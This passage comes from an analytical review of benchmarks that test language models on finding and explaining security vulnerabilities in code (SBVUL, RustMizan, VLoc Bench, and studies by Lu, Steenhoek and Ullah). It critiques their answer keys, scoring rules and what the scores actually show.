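| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 117 | 86 | 74 | 0.254 / 0.366 | 26.0% |
| Opus 5.5 (medium) | 177 | 131 | 104 | 0.310 / 0.566 | 39.0% |
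| Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 187 | 146 | 108 | 0.315 / 0.605 | 42.0% |

When a model confirmed a statement in the key, the judge accepted its explanation 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4.1, as a second judge of the two Anthropic models' answers, agreed with Sonnet on at least 96% of verdicts. The opposite mismatch, where a model gave the right cause but pointed to a different line, was more common and occurred in 30 to 84 confirmed verdicts per run.

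Pinzger and colleagues also scored the same answers on the explanation alone. Those scores imply that Opus 5.5 at its highest setting explained the flaw correctly in about 168 of the 187 vulnerable functions it flagged. It therefore gave the wrong reason in about 19, and the right reason but the wrong line in about 22. A test that marked only the line would have counted both groups as failures to understand.

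Opus 5.5 flagged 108 of the patched functions (54%), but only about 19 of those alarms described the flaw that the patch had fixed. For DeepSeek, the figure was about 10 of 121. Under the explanation-only rule, only these alarms count against the model. The rest concerned other supposed flaws, some of which may be real, since the researchers didn't check the patched functions for further vulnerabilities. Pinzger and colleagues conclude that models often fail to recognise that a patch has removed the vulnerability, but their own scores suggest otherwise.

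This counts against the surface-feature explanation, under which a model would repeat its warning after the fix. These models usually dropped that warning, even when they raised a different one.

More reasoning effort helped the models find flaws but did little to stop false alarms. When Pinzger and colleagues raised Opus 5.5 from medium to xhigh, it found and explained 15 more flaws, flagged four more patched functions and took 3.7 times as long in the checking step. Sonnet 5.5 improved more, from 22 correct functions to 36 on a sample of 49 pairs. That matched Opus at medium effort but cost three times as much. Qwen 3.8 found about the same number of flaws with and without reasoning, but raised fewer false alarms with it. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

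### One answer, two marks

Suppose the developers had fixed the unchecked length in `read_name` by changing line 4, where it enters:

```c
4      size_t len = packet[0] < 32 ? packet[0] : 32;
```

Now `len` can't exceed 32, so the copy on line 6 is safe. Suppose also that a model, given the original version, points to line 4 and explains that the sender chooses the length and nothing limits it, so the copy on line 6 can run past the end of `name`.

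SecVulEval counts this as a true positive because the fix changed line 4 and the explanation is correct. SBVUL counts it as a false positive because the unsafe operation happens on line 6, and also records a miss because the model didn't name that line.

If the developers had instead inserted a length check just before line 6, line 4 would not be among the changed lines, and the answer would probably fail in SecVulEval too. The vulnerable code and the model's answer would be the same in both cases.

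An answer can also pass in SBVUL but fail in SecVulEval. In a longer function, a model might name the right `memcpy` and explain it correctly, but add three unrelated statements. The answer would fail in SecVulEval because it includes one statement too many. In SBVUL, the function would still count as right for the right reason, although the extra statements would lower statement-level precision.

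### Are the lines of the fix a fair answer key?

Developers can often fix a flaw in more than one place, and a model that sees only the vulnerable code can't tell which place they chose. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, had AI agents repair the same ordinary bugs under several conditions and compared the patches that worked. When a model had produced at least two working patches for a bug, the patches changed different lines in 39% of cases on a Python benchmark and 45% on a Java one. A patch "worked" if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some may be worse than others. Security fixes may also vary less than ordinary ones. Even so, scoring answers against a single patch would count many reasonable ones as wrong.

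When a fix only adds code, such as the length check in `read_name`, the key also has to mark existing code as the faulty location. Researchers who study how to locate ordinary bugs choose that location in different ways. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) treats the program element right after the insertion as faulty. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also includes the location just before it, if both are in the same scope. For a check inserted before line 6 of `read_name`, only line 6 would be correct under the 2018 convention, while line 4 would also be correct under the 2023 convention.

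In Pinzger and colleagues' sample, 58 of the 200 patches only inserted code. The patches changed just 37% of the 380 exploitable statements, and in 113 functions they changed none. Someone who pointed to an exploitable statement in one of those functions would get no credit if only the lines changed by the fix counted as correct. Fixes can also include irrelevant lines. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) found unrelated changes in 19% of the vulnerability patches inspected by hand.

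The reasons for using fix lines are mainly practical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of AI agents that repair bugs, uses the files in the developers' patch as its answer key because they give every agent the same reproducible target, though it acknowledges that an equivalent patch might change other files. Fix lines also require little enough manual work for a dataset of SecVulEval's size, whereas Pinzger and colleagues' key required two people to judge every function and covers only 200.

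An answer key of exploitable statements suits an out-of-bounds write, which happens at a definite statement, better than a missing permission check or memory that the program never releases. Pinzger and colleagues replaced four pairs because the vulnerable function contained no exploitable statement. Opus 5.5 was right on 84% of the out-of-bounds flaws at its highest setting, but on at most one of the five resource-management flaws. Some of that difference may be because resource-management flaws lack an obvious line to name.

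Other researchers judge an answer by whether it would help someone fix the flaw. In *Agent That Debugs* (2025), a location is correct if a patch made there is equivalent to the developers' patch. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes using a model to judge whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw. Both approaches allow several right answers, but the second is looser, and a vague recommendation to validate all input might pass.

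Fix lines are a fair answer key only if other answers are also accepted. SecVulEval reduces this problem by accepting sinks as well, but it can still mark a correct explanation wrong when it is attached to some other relevant line.

### How much of the improvement comes from the models

The headline F1 scores, 0.24 for SecVulEval and 0.41 for SBVUL, are not directly comparable because SecVulEval's "statement-level" score counts functions, while SBVUL's counts individual statements. A better comparison is SBVUL's function-level score for labels that are correct for the right reason, which was 0.64 for Opus 5.5. SBVUL's test also had a higher share of vulnerable functions. With the same share, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SecVulEval score would rise from 0.24 to about 0.28, still well below 0.64.

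Neither team ran the other's models, so we can't tell exactly how much of that difference comes from the models and how much from the method. Within SBVUL, the choice of model mattered a lot. With the same instructions and marking, the right-reason score ranged from 0.35 for Qwen 3.8 to 0.64 for Opus 5.5, so the method alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Heavy use of the project's other files doesn't explain Opus's lead. At medium effort, it made two to five tool calls per function in each step and still did better than DeepSeek V4.1, which made 25 or more.

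Results also depend on the procedure used with the model. SBVUL's checking step raised precision by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 but lowered recall. Pinzger and colleagues also list three earlier systems that all used GPT-4o on PrimeVul's full set of 435 pairs. GPTLens labelled 10.1% of the pairs correctly, VulTrial 18.6% and VulTriage 33.8%. A better procedure can therefore more than triple the same model's score, at least when only the labels are scored.

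The scoring rule can have an equally large effect. At its highest setting, Opus 5.5 got 42% of pairs right on labels alone, and 36.5% when the statement and explanation also had to be right. The same answers were correct for 75.5% of pairs under the explanation-only rule, which ignores alarms about other flaws. But differences in scoring probably don't explain the improvement since SecVulEval, because SecVulEval's markers accepted more locations than SBVUL's key does and were stricter only in limiting unrelated statements.

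The newer models may also have been helped by training data that covered these vulnerabilities. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities in SBVUL date from 2021 and 2022, before the models' training ended. Pinzger and colleagues argue that the many alarms on patched functions show that the models weren't simply recalling the fixes. This argument is weak because few of those alarms concerned the fixed flaw. A model that had memorised a vulnerability and its fix could also report the flaw in the old version and not in the patched one.

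## RustMizan and VLoc Bench: agents that can explore the code

A model that sees only one function may name the wrong line because the evidence is in another file, which an agent with a command line could open. RustMizan and VLoc Bench, two benchmarks from 2026, test whether this access closes the gap between detection and localisation. Localisation scores stayed low on both. RustMizan's published results appear to show a wide gap, but its detection scores are also weak.

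### Four answers from one run

For *RustMizan*, Elsayed, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 42 known memory-safety flaws from 25 packages ("crates") written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors but lets programmers switch some of the checks off. For each flaw, they prepared up to three programs by hand: the whole crate, the file with the flaw, and the function with the flaw. The two smaller versions include whatever other code they need to compile. For the 35 flaws that had a fix, they did the same with the patched code. This produced 173 variants (77 crates, 39 files and 57 functions), of which 95 are vulnerable and 78 are patched.

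Two reviewers used the CVE entry, the developers' discussion and the code to identify the faulty functions and lines for each flaw, rather than copying the lines that the fix changed.

Each agent had a command line, the Rust compiler and up to an hour per variant. It then wrote a single structured answer with an explanation, a yes/no verdict, the CWE types, the vulnerable functions and the vulnerable line numbers. Elsayed and colleagues scored everything except the explanation. The four models are older than Opus 5.5, which did best in SBVUL.

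| Model | Detection accuracy | CWE type F1 | Function F1 | Line F1 | At least one correct function | At least one correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 17.0 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 44 of 95 | 45 of 95 |
| GPT 5.4 | 64.2% | 16.0 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 44 of 95 | 44 of 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2% | 22.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 50 of 95 | 35 of 95 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.1% | 13.7 | 24.6 | 20.2 | 42 of 95 | 41 of 95 |

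Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the models "detect but struggle to localize", and describe detection as well above chance.

### How much detection is there?

A program that always answers "vulnerable" would be right on 95 of the 173 variants, or 54.9%. Qwen was right on 97 and Gemini on 99.

Formatting explains part of this. Gemini gave no readable answer for 11.6% of the variants and Qwen for 9.8%, and these cases were counted as wrong. Excluding them raises Gemini's accuracy to about 65% and Qwen's to about 62%, close to the other two models. But even Claude, the most accurate, was right on only 17 more variants than the constant answer. Many of the variants are different versions of the same flaw, so this lead is less impressive than it would be across 173 separate flaws.

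Claude's detection score, corrected for guessing with the constant answer as the baseline, is 17 ÷ 78, or 0.22. Its line F1 is 0.23 on a scale of zero to one. Accuracy and F1 measure different things, but most of the apparent 40-point gap arises because the baseline is near 55% for accuracy and near zero for F1.

The published totals also don't show how often a model detected a flaw and then missed the line. Claude gave 112 correct verdicts, but the paper doesn't say how many of those were on vulnerable code. Assuming that Claude said "vulnerable" whenever it named a correct line, and ignoring its one unreadable answer, all of these cases fit its scores:

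| Vulnerable variants flagged | Patched variants flagged | Detected flaws with at least one correct line |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 95 | 11 of 78 | 100% |
| 70 of 95 | 36 of 78 | 64% |
| 95 of 95 | 61 of 78 | 47% |

In the top row, Claude misses half of the flaws but finds a correct line in every one it detects, so there is no gap between detection and localisation. In the bottom row the gap is large, but Claude also flags 78% of the patched code, so its detection is not good. By this measure, Claude can't have been both a good detector and a poor localiser.

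Elsayed and colleagues released the full logs of all four models, so anyone can find out which row is closest. The logs would show whether a model got the verdict and the lines right for each variant, and whether it changed its verdict after the fix. The paper reports only separate totals for each task and a chart showing where each model found a correct line.

### What the line scores count

False alarms also lower the line F1. Elsayed and colleagues add up the correct, wrong and missed lines across all variants before calculating F1. A patched variant has no correct lines, so every line an agent names there counts as wrong.

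Suppose a vulnerable function has four faulty lines, and an agent names four lines, two of them correct. Its precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.50. If it also names the same four lines in the patched version, only two of its eight answers are correct. Precision falls to 25% and F1 to 0.33, although the agent located the real flaw just as well.

The "at least one correct line" figures avoid this problem because they cover only vulnerable variants. They can still overstate an agent's ability because there is no penalty for naming many lines. Even so, finding a correct line in 35 to 45 of 95 variants is better than one would expect from an F1 of about 20%.

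Claude, GPT and Qwen each named a correct line in about as many variants as they named a correct function. They probably had more trouble finding the right function than finding a faulty line inside it. Gemini, however, named a correct function but no correct line in at least 15 variants.

### Did the command line help?

Elsayed and colleagues also gave each model all the code in a single prompt, with no tools and only one chance to answer. Gemini named a correct function in 30 vulnerable variants this way and in 50 with tools. With tools, Claude rose from 37 to 44 and Qwen from 37 to 42, while GPT 5.4 fell from 48 to 44.

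Much of Gemini's and Claude's improvement may have come from finishing more of their answers. Without tools, 61.8% of Gemini's answers and 27.2% of Claude's were unreadable, mostly because they hit length limits. Qwen's improvement is better evidence that exploring the code helps, because Qwen had more unreadable answers with tools than without.

### Less code to search

The amount of code made a bigger difference. All four models had their highest line F1 on the function-sized programs.

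| Model | Line F1, whole crate | Line F1, function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.6 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.7 | 37.2 |

Elsayed and colleagues attribute the difference to context, reasoning that each size contains the same vulnerability. But the crate set includes every flaw, while the function set omits several, including all eight from rusqlite, a database package where the models almost never found a correct line. Without those eight, the crate scores would probably be higher and the difference smaller.

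Guessing is easier in a short program, but the scores more than doubled for three of the four models, which suggests that some of their failures on whole crates were failures to search. A model that didn't know how the flaw worked would gain little from a smaller program beyond easier guessing. The smaller programs still include the code that the function needs to compile, so these results don't show that context is useless.

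### Misleading comments and names

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the wording of the code by automatically editing the programs without changing their behaviour. They removed the original comments before making either set of edits described here.

The neutral edits changed the layout, rewrote loops, added bland comments and gave functions and variables near the flaw meaningless names. The misleading edits added comments claiming that the code was safe and used names such as `safe_fn_1` and `checked_var_1`. They also inserted blocks of code that the compiler always skips. These are the line F1 scores:

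| Model | Original | Neutral edits | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | 25.2 | 14.7 |

The neutral edits lowered the average by only 0.5 points because Qwen gained 5.0 while the other three models lost between 1.1 and 3.5. Each model ran only once on each set, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The misleading edits lowered the average by 5.6 points, or about 27%, and all four models scored lower.

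It is fairer to compare the misleading edits with the neutral edits than with the original code, because both kinds of edit remove the old comments and add new text. By this comparison, Qwen lost 10.5 points and Claude 6.9, but GPT lost only 2.1 and Gemini 1.0. The evidence that misleading text hurts localisation is therefore much stronger for Qwen and Claude than for GPT and Gemini.

The reason their scores fell is less clear. The models may have believed the comments, or they may have failed to notice that the skipped blocks never run. In the paper's example of a skipped block, the code writes 128 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. An agent that reported this would be right that the code contains an out-of-bounds write, but would lose points for naming the wrong lines. The misleading set combines the comments, names and skipped blocks, so the scores can't separate the two errors. The paper also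 reports only line F1 for these runs, so it doesn't show whether the agents changed their verdicts or just the lines they named.

Elsayed and colleagues used the neutral edits mainly to check whether models had memorised the flaws. To confirm that this check works, they trained three small models on the benchmark's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, gave the right verdict on every original variant and reached a line F1 of 78.7. After the misleading edits, its verdicts were all still correct, but its line F1 fell by at least 44 points, probably because the edits had moved the lines it had memorised. Memorisation can therefore produce a large gap between detection and localisation.

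The four main models showed no comparable collapse, so they probably weren't reciting memorised line numbers on a large scale. The researchers found one case where Gemini recalled a CVE number and specific lines from memory, but they searched only a small part of the logs.

### VLoc Bench: which files?

VLoc Bench requires a less precise location, but in much larger programs. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 security fixes from 290 open-source repositories. The agent receives a general description of one CWE type and can search the code with up to 15 read-only commands, but it can't compile or run anything. It must list the files that contain the weakness or report that it found none.

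The answer key for each task is the set of source files that the fix changed, excluding tests and documentation, with a median of three files. Each task gets an F1 score for the files the agent names, and the overall score is the average across tasks. Naming the right file is weaker evidence of understanding than identifying the right line and explaining the vulnerability correctly.

All the models scored low. GPT-5.5 did best, with a file F1 of 0.229 at its highest reasoning effort. GLM-5.2, a large open model, scored 0.186 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.152. Semgrep, a conventional checker that searches for known patterns, scored 0.086. In 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models named a correct file. The researchers left out Anthropic's models because of cost.

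GPT-5.5 had some partial success that the averages don't show. It named at least one correct file in 36% of tasks, only wrong files in 48%, and no files in the remaining 16%.

As in RustMizan, size mattered a great deal. The average score across all models was 0.598 for repositories under 100 KB and 0.058 for those over 10 MB, though only 20 repositories were under 100 KB. Part of this difference arises because small repositories have fewer files to choose from, which makes guessing easier.

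In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 improved only modestly when they raised its limit from 15 commands to 30, and did much worse with 100. They suggest that it kept finding new candidates faster than it could rule them out.

### The same search after the fix

The *Antares* report introduces three small models that Cisco trained for this kind of search. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.223, almost level with GPT-5.5. When Cisco released the two smaller models in July, it claimed that they performed similarly to much larger ones, including GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026).

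In the second half of VLoc Bench, the agent gets the patched repository with the same instructions and should report no files. Vijay and colleagues didn't run this half for their August report. Priyanshu and colleagues ran it for all 27 models and published the results in September. The table compares how often five of the models reported no files before and after the fix. The "before" figures come from the breakdown of answers, which doesn't give GPT-5.5's effort setting, so the table shows both of its results on patched code.

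| Model | File F1 | No files reported, vulnerable code | No files reported, patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221–0.229 | 15.8% | 19.2% (default), 27.9% (highest effort) |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 70.2% | 75.0% |

Most of these models were about as likely to report a vulnerability after the fix as before it. Qwen reported nothing for 75% of the patched repositories, but this is weak evidence of caution, since it also reported nothing for 70% of the vulnerable ones, usually because it ran out of commands.

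An agent that never found the flaw has no reason to change its answer when the flaw is removed, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models failed to understand the fixes. GPT-5.5 named a correct file in only about a third of the vulnerable repositories, so the fix could have changed its answer for the right reason in at most about a third of cases.

GLM-5.2 is the exception. The share of repositories in which it reported no files rose by 29 percentage points after the fix, close to the share of vulnerable repositories in which it had named a correct file (about 30%). This would be expected if it stopped reporting files whenever the fix removed a flaw it had found, but only a task-by-task comparison could confirm this.

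As with SBVUL, some reports on patched code may be correct, since they could describe other vulnerabilities. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't check for this. The scores also don't show whether an agent named the same files before and after the fix.

Antares-3B's training offers a simpler explanation for its result. The model reported files in 96.6% of the patched repositories, almost as often as in the vulnerable ones. Vijay and colleagues had trained it on repositories that each contained a known vulnerability, so reporting no files was never the right answer. Their rewards also encouraged it to submit files and discouraged it from giving up early.

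## Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

RustMizan's agents had to explain their verdicts, but Elsayed and colleagues didn't score the explanations. Other researchers have scored such explanations and often found wrong ones accompanying correct verdicts. The most detailed of these studies, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that 30.3% of the models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. But the verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, so many of the correct ones may have been lucky guesses. A written explanation may also reveal little about how a model reached its verdict.

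### Two earlier studies

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, a test that scores a model's reasoning separately from its answer. Ullah, Han and colleagues wrote a short explanation for each of 228 pieces of C and Python code and compared the models' explanations with their own.

 

Of the 228 pieces of code, 48 are handwritten, 30 come from real projects, and 150 are altered versions made to test robustness. The researchers used a vote across three automatic measures, one of them GPT-4's judgement, to decide whether each explanation matched. They checked 100 results by hand and found that the vote was wrong in seven.

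GPT-4 did best, with up to 43 correct answers on the 48 handwritten programs. Answers and explanations usually agreed, but every model sometimes gave a correct explanation and then the wrong answer. The models also gave correct answers for wrong reasons.

One of the programs prepares text for a web page. It rejects strings of 32 or more characters and sets aside a 129-byte buffer for the result, which allows four bytes per character. But it replaces each ampersand with five characters, so 26 ampersands overflow the buffer. Google's codechat-bison correctly labelled the program vulnerable but gave the wrong reason, that the code didn't check the length of the string. In ten runs with the same prompt, it labelled the program vulnerable nine times and safe once.

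A few months later, *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors in models' explanations by hand. The latest version, retitled *To Err is Machine*, examined 300 explanations and found errors in 56%. The models had particular trouble with checks on the bounds of a buffer or on whether a pointer is NULL. In the first version, 76 of the 159 explanations that dealt with such a check got it wrong, for example by claiming that it didn't exist.

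Steenhoek and colleagues examined only "vulnerable" verdicts. These included false alarms on patched code, where a sound explanation is hardly possible, so the 56% is not the share of correct verdicts with wrong explanations. The first version of the paper has a more relevant comparison. For eight models, the share of vulnerable functions with a correct result fell by 24% to 50% when the model also had to give the right root cause.

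The first version also tested seven models on 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, two common command-line tools. Each model received the bug report, a test case and the source code, and had to name the faulty lines. Together, the models located six of the bugs. GPT-3.5 located four and GPT-4 none. In an earlier study, each of the 27 bugs was located by at least one professional engineer, but the engineers, unlike the models, could run the programs. The latest version of the paper leaves this test out.

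### Ten models and 114 vulnerabilities

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly classifies some code as vulnerable, but its explanation identifies a call to `sprintf` as the flaw. The actual flaw is a call to `strncpy`, which the explanation describes favourably. Programmers often warn against `sprintf` because it has no length limit, and recommend `strncpy` because it has one. A model that had learned this advice but didn't trace what the code does could easily make this mistake, and its answer would still be correct on a yes/no test.

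Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects, each paired with its patched version. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and all were older than those tested with SBVUL and RustMizan. Along with each function, the models received related code, including its callers, the functions it calls and the relevant type definitions. Missing context is therefore a less likely cause of failure here than in tests of isolated functions.

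Each model answered two prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable and why. The other asked whether the code contained a flaw of a named CWE type.

Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to draft an account of each vulnerability's root cause from the CVE entries, the fixes and the developers' discussions, and then checked the accounts themselves. GPT-5 then judged whether each model's explanation matched the account. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, two researchers reviewed 200 explanations that GPT-5 had rejected and found that it had wrongly rejected six (3%). This check didn't measure how often GPT-5 accepted wrong explanations.

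### How much the 30.3% shows

Lu and colleagues counted 2,394 correct verdicts across both prompts, and 725 of them (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. The first version of the paper reported 36.4%.

With the basic prompt, the ten models gave 2,280 verdicts, of which 1,172 (51%) were correct, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. The remaining 1,222 correct verdicts came from the prompt that named the CWE type, where accuracy was about 54%.

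Lu and colleagues contrast detection F1 scores of over 60% for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning scores below 50%. But half of the functions are vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have an F1 of 67%.

A model can score near 50% accuracy without guessing. If it finds and explains every flaw but repeats the same warning after every fix, it will be correct on about half of the functions, always for the right reason. A model that guesses at random and makes up an explanation will get a similar score, but its correct verdicts will almost never have the right reason. The 30.3% could come from a mixture of these two behaviours. Since the models weren't good at detection on this test, the figure doesn't show that models which are good at detection are bad at explanation.

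The 2,394 correct verdicts also include "safe" verdicts on patched code, for which a correct explanation is harder to define. A full explanation for the patched `read_name` from the first section would cite the check on line 5, which stops any length above 32. A model might instead report only that it found no problem, which is true but doesn't show that it detected the check.

Lu and colleagues score such answers differently across the study. Their reasoning F1 counts any "safe" verdict on patched code as correct, whatever the explanation. In their comparison of patched pairs, the model must also explain why the fix works. They don't specify which rule applies to the 725.

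The choice could greatly change the result. If half of the correct verdicts were "safe" and none of those counted as badly reasoned, all 725 errors would fall on the other 1,197 verdicts, and 61% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts would be badly reasoned. If vague "safe" answers counted as errors, the share for "vulnerable" verdicts could be well below 30%.

### Both versions of the same function

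Patched pairs are a better test, because a model can't do well on them by repeating one answer. In Lu and colleagues' study, every model gave the right verdict and a valid explanation for both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. Random guessing would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs but wouldn't produce valid explanations, so the best models probably had some real ability. The newer Opus 5.5 reached 36.5% in SBVUL, where it also had to name the right statement.

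Steenhoek and colleagues found that the models they tested gave the vulnerable and fixed code the same verdict in 69.7% of pairs. In the first version of their paper, that figure was 76%. On average, the models in that version judged both correctly in 16% of pairs and both incorrectly in 8%.

A model that gives the two versions in a pair different verdicts at random will get both wrong about as often as it gets both right. WizardCoder gave different verdicts for 29 of the 50 pairs, more than any other model, but it got both right in 17 pairs and both wrong in 12. Much of its apparent sensitivity to the fix was probably chance.

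### The same flaw in altered code

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still explain a flaw after edits that didn't change what the program does. They took small programs from Juliet, the public collection that VulDetectBench also used, and applied edits chosen from 26 kinds, such as renaming variables, rewriting loops and adding functions that do nothing useful. They left the lines responsible for the flaw unchanged.

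The table gives reasoning F1, in per cent, before and after the edits. A vulnerable program counts as a success only if the model gives both the right verdict and the right explanation.

| Model | Basic prompt, before | After | CWE type named, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
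| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Lu and colleagues report average falls of 26.7% and 14.5%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the average score halved with the basic prompt and fell by about a quarter with the CWE type named.

A model that relied on familiar wording would lose points in this way, and so would one that remembered the Juliet programs, which have been public for years. But some of the edits make the code harder to follow. If a simple condition becomes a call to a new function, the model has to work out what that function returns. A model that knows how the flaw works could still get this wrong, and the scores don't separate the effect of new names from the effect of extra steps.

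Some edits may also have changed what the programs do. Lu and colleagues checked that each altered program compiled, and had three language models vote on whether it was equivalent to the original. One example in the first version of the paper passed these checks even though it isn't equivalent. The original program frees a block of memory and then always uses it. The altered program uses it only if a new function returns a number other than zero. In simplified form, the function is:

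```cpp
int math_func2(int a, int b, int c)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 1 / 2; ++i)
        return a + b - c;
}
```

In C++, dividing the whole number 1 by 2 gives 0, so the loop never runs and the function ends without returning a value. C++ doesn't define what happens next, so the altered program may never reach the flaw. A model that reported the missing return value would have found a real fault, but its explanation wouldn't match the answer key. One bad example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it means the models' errors may not account for the whole fall.

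The result also differs from RustMizan's, where neutral edits lowered the average line score by only 0.5 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because RustMizan tested newer models that could explore the code, and it scored them on locating the vulnerability.

### Twelve kinds of error

Two researchers on Lu and colleagues' team read 200 of the rejected explanations, 20 from each model, to find out what went wrong. They identified 12 kinds of error in four groups. The invented examples below show how each error might look in an explanation of `read_name`.

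| Group | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Looking in the wrong place | Discusses `save_name` and ignores the copy |
| Understanding the code | Data flow | Doesn't realise that `len` comes from the packet |
| | Control flow | Thinks the copy still runs after the patched version returns −1 |
| | Meaning within a function | Thinks `memcpy` stops at the first zero byte |
| | Meaning across functions | Thinks `save_name` checks the length before the copy happens |
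| Reasoning | Incomplete evidence | Calls the patched version unsafe without considering its length check |
| | Spurious cause | Calls the code vulnerable simply because it uses `memcpy` |
| | False premise | Assumes that only trusted programs send packets |
| | Contradiction | States that `len` can be 200 and that it never exceeds 32 |
| Generated text | Hallucination | Blames a call to `strcpy` that isn't there |
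| | Over-inference | Builds an elaborate attack on a minor clue |
| | Redundancy | Repeats general advice about checking input |

An explanation can contain several errors, and one may lead to another. For example, a model that misreads the control flow may then overlook evidence that the code is safe. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 assign up to four error labels to each explanation in the larger set. Most were errors in understanding the code or in reasoning. Even the strongest models often failed to track untrusted input or to work out which values a condition allows. Lu and colleagues conclude that these problems matter more than occasional hallucinations.

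They then tried to reduce the errors with a training method called DAGVUL. The model learns to write its analysis as a graph in which each step cites the facts or earlier steps that support it. Every line of reasoning ends in either a flaw or a reason why the code is safe. The model first learns from 8,157 worked examples, then makes new attempts and is rewarded for complete graphs and correct conclusions.

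In the first version of the paper, this training raised the reasoning F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 54% to 71% with the basic prompt. Based on the published precision and recall, the number of vulnerable functions it explained correctly rose only from 31 to 33 out of 57, while its false alarms fell from 27 to 3, so the training mostly taught it to recognise safe code. When the prompt named the CWE type, however, correct explanations rose from 24 to 40 and false alarms from 2 to 9.

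### Missing knowledge or surface features?

Of the 12 errors, "spurious cause" is closest to a reaction to surface features. Few of the others suggest that a model doesn't know how a type of flaw works. Most of the errors look like failures to apply general knowledge to a particular program, which is a narrower problem than lacking that knowledge. For example, someone can understand buffer overflows and still lose track of where `len` came from.

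A model that does better when told the CWE type probably already knew something about the mechanism, because the words "use after free" don't explain how to trace a block of memory through a program. But the hint also rules out explanations about the wrong type of flaw, which would raise the score even if the model understood no more than before.

The labels describe the text of an explanation, so they can't establish what caused the verdict. Suppose a model classifies code as vulnerable because it contains the word `memcpy`, then writes a plausible but false account of the data flow. A reader will label this a data-flow error, and would label it a spurious cause only if the explanation explicitly gave the mere presence of `memcpy` as the reason. The labels therefore probably understate the role of surface features.

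The misread checks in Steenhoek and colleagues' study raise a similar problem. In the first version, the models made errors in 48% of explanations involving bounds or NULL checks, but in only 6% of those involving pointer operations and 8% of those involving integer arithmetic. The models may have expected code of a certain kind to lack a check, but the choice of sample could also explain the errors. It contained only "vulnerable" verdicts, and fixes often consist of an added check, so a model that had called a patched function vulnerable could hardly defend its answer without overlooking the check or denying that it worked.

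In the latest version of their paper, Steenhoek and colleagues tested what happened when they pointed out the checks in the code. The models misread the checks less often, but their verdicts barely improved. If misreading the checks had been the main cause of the wrong verdicts, the verdicts should have improved more.

Changing the code gives more direct evidence of whether models rely on surface features. When Ullah and colleagues gave unsafe functions names containing "non_vulnerable", Code Llama 34B switched from a correct to a wrong answer on 9 of 12 programs with the simplest prompt. GPT-4 didn't switch on any with that prompt, so reliance on names varied between models.

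### Does an explanation show how the model decided?

Steenhoek and colleagues first obtained a verdict, then showed it to the model and asked for the reasoning behind it, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. The verdict may have had a reasonable basis that the model described badly, or it may have had no good basis and the model generated a justification afterwards.

Asking a model for its reasoning first gives the reasoning a chance to affect the verdict, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In one of Ullah and colleagues' examples, Google's chat-bison analysed a program that passes commands to the operating system. Its reasoning included the observation that the program blocks semicolons but not other dangerous characters, and the correct conclusion that an attacker could inject a command, but its final verdict was that the code was safe.

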